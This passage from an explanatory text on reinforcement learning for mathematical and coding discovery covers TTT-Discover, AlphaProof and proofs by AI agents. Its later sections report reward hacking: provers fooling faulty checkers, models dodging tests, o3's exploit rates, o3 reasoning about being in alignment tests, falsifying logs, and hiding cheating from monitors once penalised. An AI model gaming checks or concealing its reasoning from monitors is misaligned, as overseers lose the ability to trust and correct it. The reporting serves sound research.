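The fraction is the factor by which the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $1/\kappa$ would multiply the completion's probability. To see its effect, suppose that a group contains 64 programs and that $\kappa$ is 10:

| Score | Number of programs | Advantage with average reward | Advantage with TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
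| 1.0 | 60 | −0.01 | −0.70 |
| 1.1 | 3 | +0.09 | −0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1 | +0.49 | +42.9 |

TTT-Discover reinforces only the best program here and penalises even the three that are better than average. A fixed $\kappa$ can make training unstable early or too weak later, so the method adjusts $\kappa$ during the run.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with the best of 25,600 completions from the same model without further training. These are some of their results:

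| Problem | Better result | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600, no training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for an H100 chip, in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
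| Programming contest about fishing nets | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The first problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to find how evenly the differences between two halves of a set of whole numbers can be spread. Repeated sampling without training also beat the earlier record on this problem and achieved over a third of the total improvement. On the chip program, however, its best program took nearly four times as long to run as the best human one. TTT-Discover did not set a record on the second inequality or on another chip-programming task.

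### How much the weight updates added

Best-of-25,600 sampling is a weak search because no attempt can build on an earlier one. A fairer test gives the model the archive but leaves its weights fixed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran this test on the H100 program, using the same number of completions each time. The table shows the fastest running time in microseconds, measured on their own system.

| Training | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
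|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Search with the archive accounts for most of the improvement. Adding ordinary policy-gradient training, which maximises the average reward, reduced the running time by 0.4% without the archive and by 4% with it. Training with TTT-Discover's objective reduced the running time by 42% compared with archive search alone, enough to beat the best human program, which took 1,371 microseconds. The same objective barely reduced the running time when every attempt started afresh.

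The record on this problem therefore depended on combining weight changes with search and an unusual objective. The comparison covers a single problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve the weaker versions. On another task, removing measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells, evolutionary search with fixed weights did almost as well as TTT-Discover. On one dataset, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for TTT-Discover and 0.64 for the best earlier method.

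*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a later method, *Guidance-TTT*, that trains only a small model that proposes high-level changes to a solution. This avoids having to adapt the much larger model that writes the solutions.

### Discoveries that could turn out to be exploits

The winning H100 program was new as a whole but used familiar techniques. It merged several operations to reduce memory traffic, stored some numbers at lower precision and left the largest multiplication to a standard library. The competition's organisers described this as similar to the best human approach, but better executed. The training data probably did not contain this exact program, though its parts were common.

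The Erdős record is harder to classify. It rests on a list of 600 numbers, whereas the best human solution used 51. Nobody had found this list before, so it was certainly absent from the data. But the model wrote a program to compute the list by combining standard optimisation methods, and that code may have been only moderately improbable for the base model.

In two cases, outside reviewers pointed out that a better score might not mean a better solution. The competition organisers warned that lower precision, which the rules allowed, could make the H100 program numerically unstable in full workloads. The biologist Eric Sun noted that better scores on noise removal may not lead to new biological insights. If they don't, the improved algorithm is closer to a benchmark exploit than to a discovery, although the training run would have been the same in either case.

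### AlphaProof's variants of a theorem

TTT-Discover needs a reward that rises with each small improvement. A proof is usually either valid or not, so a model that can't prove a theorem gets no signal from trying. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in the formal language Lean. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates millions of variants and learns from those it can solve. If some variants are easier than others, they can serve as intermediate steps, like the closely spaced lengths in the multiplication experiments.

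AlphaProof first practised on 80 million formal problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it kept training on variants of the contest problems until it found full solutions. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

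AlphaProof is modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and combines learning with a tree search rather than using the policy gradients described in earlier sections. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search. One model proposes proof steps and estimates how far each unfinished branch is from a complete proof, while Lean immediately rejects invalid steps. The system then trains the model on the proofs it has found. This resembles fine-tuning on correct samples, except that search determines which samples the model is trained on.

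The contest result doesn't show how much the training on variants added, because AlphaProof also searched for days. On PutnamBench, a set of university-level contest problems, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that AlphaProof solved 56.1% using 500 days of computing on a Google AI chip for each problem, while the Seed-Prover 1.5 system solved 87.9%. The systems differ in their models, training and search, so the scores can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

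According to the *Lectures*, AlphaProof sometimes finds correct proofs that differ from the known human ones. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped mark the Olympiad solutions, was impressed by one non-obvious construction. Such a proof can be new even when each step is of a common type. Finding out whether it was also improbable would require measuring how often the model produced it before training on the variants.

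### Recent proofs by unreleased models

AI systems have since gone well beyond contest problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by its agents that a fluid starting from rest and driven by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in finite time. The proof addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem's official version, described it that month as "apparently" settled. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel and generated about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

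The public record doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to such results. OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, which was internal. Pretraining on mathematical papers, supervised examples of reasoning, policy gradients or the search itself could have contributed a great deal to the proof. If the agents' output had consisted of independent attempts of 20,000 tokens each, there would have been 6.5 million attempts, and an idea with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would be expected to appear six or seven times without any further training.

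Policy gradients probably contributed to the results in OpenAI's October 2026 collection, since OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, but here too outsiders can't tell how much. The collection contains 372 groups of results, most of them from an unreleased model that used an average of three hours of computing per result. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and selected which outputs to include. Jiang and colleagues argue that researchers must report the reward, the way the model interacted with its tools and the computing budget before anyone can attribute gains to reinforcement learning. It would also help to run the same search with the model from before reinforcement learning.

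### Proofs that fool the checker

Provers can earn reward without a valid proof even when the reward comes from a proof checker, which is about as reliable as a reward can be. Kripner and Straka found that the Lean interface they used accepted some invalid proofs. They corrected the problem and checked every final proof independently. Jiang and colleagues cite audits of reward programs that compiled a proof and scanned its text for forbidden shortcuts. Some of these programs accepted proofs with hidden assumptions, and a stricter check by Lean's core then rejected those proofs.

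Training a prover with a faulty checker would reinforce an invalid proof that the checker accepts as strongly as a valid one. On a theorem that the model can't prove, the invalid proof may also be the only completion that earns a reward, as in the hard coding task above.

A model can also satisfy a perfect checker by proving the wrong statement. A program that translates a problem into formal language may change its meaning, and the new version may be much easier to prove. Jiang and colleagues cite a test in which a false statement became provable this way. The checker is right to accept such a proof, because the error is in the translated statement.

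### Over-optimised summaries and coding exploits

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used it to train policies that moved progressively further from the starting model. People liked the summaries more at first and then much less, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Some of the worst summaries were dense and misspelt, and ended in a crude plea with the word "pls". Such language is common on Reddit, so the data contained it, but it was improbable in a summary. The reward model was trained on too few summaries of this kind to predict that people would dislike them.

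Tests for code also measure only part of what the developers want, although they look more objective. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model that learned during training to avoid the tests instead of passing them. The exploits became widespread during the run because they worked on many tasks.

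Finished models exploit scoring too, at rates that depend heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed the difference to o3 being able to see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Exploits may also have been easier to find than real improvements in those tasks.

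These rates describe the model after all its training, so they don't establish that policy gradients caused the behaviour. The pretraining data certainly contained the ideas behind the exploits, although it describes such tricks far more often than it demonstrates them. A base model may try one occasionally, and a trainer that checks only the test results then reinforces it.

### Reasoning about the grader

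A model that considers how its work will be graded can find exploits, but it can also write better code, for example by preparing for tests it can't see. OpenAI measured such reasoning in o3 at several points during its capability training, which came before any safety training and included no alignment environments. Some of the measurements used alignment evaluations, which test whether a model misbehaves when it has an opportunity or an incentive. The share of samples in which o3 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

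On evaluations of difficult engineering work, o3 never reasoned during this training that it was in an alignment test. The training may still have made such reasoning more likely there. The rise from 2% to 20.6% multiplied the odds by about 13. If the starting rate on engineering tasks were one in 100,000, the same increase in the logit would raise it only to about one in 8,000, too rare to show up in a moderate number of samples. Reasoning about grading and oversight more broadly did increase on both kinds of evaluation.

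This reasoning most likely helped o3 earn rewards on some training tasks and then carried over to other prompts through the shared weights. It is unlikely to be a useless habit like the goblins, because it became more common even where the reasoning stayed about the same length, and because the increase depended on the incentives in the prompt. In one test, the prompt stated that a score above a threshold would prevent the model's deployment, and reasoning about being evaluated rose substantially during training. There was no such rise when the prompt stated that a score below the threshold would prevent deployment.

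Successful exploits can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI observed very few of them in the training environments over this period. The new reasoning also didn't consistently make o3 behave better or worse. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight and rewards, but its rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end as at the start.

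At a rate of 2%, this behaviour would already appear about ten times in 512 completions, so it was never far outside what the model could be expected to sample. Pretraining data includes discussions of how people test AI models, but few examples of a model reasoning about its own grader during a task. The training in question did not include the alignment prompts, so no update directly reinforced this reasoning in response to them.

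In a test with an impossible coding task, reasoning about grading or oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples between late capability training and the released o3. In another test, where the instructions strongly pushed the model towards a goal it could reach by falsifying logs, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had just stopped writing this reasoning down. Baker and colleagues had already seen the second outcome in coding experiments, where penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating eventually led it to cheat without mentioning it.
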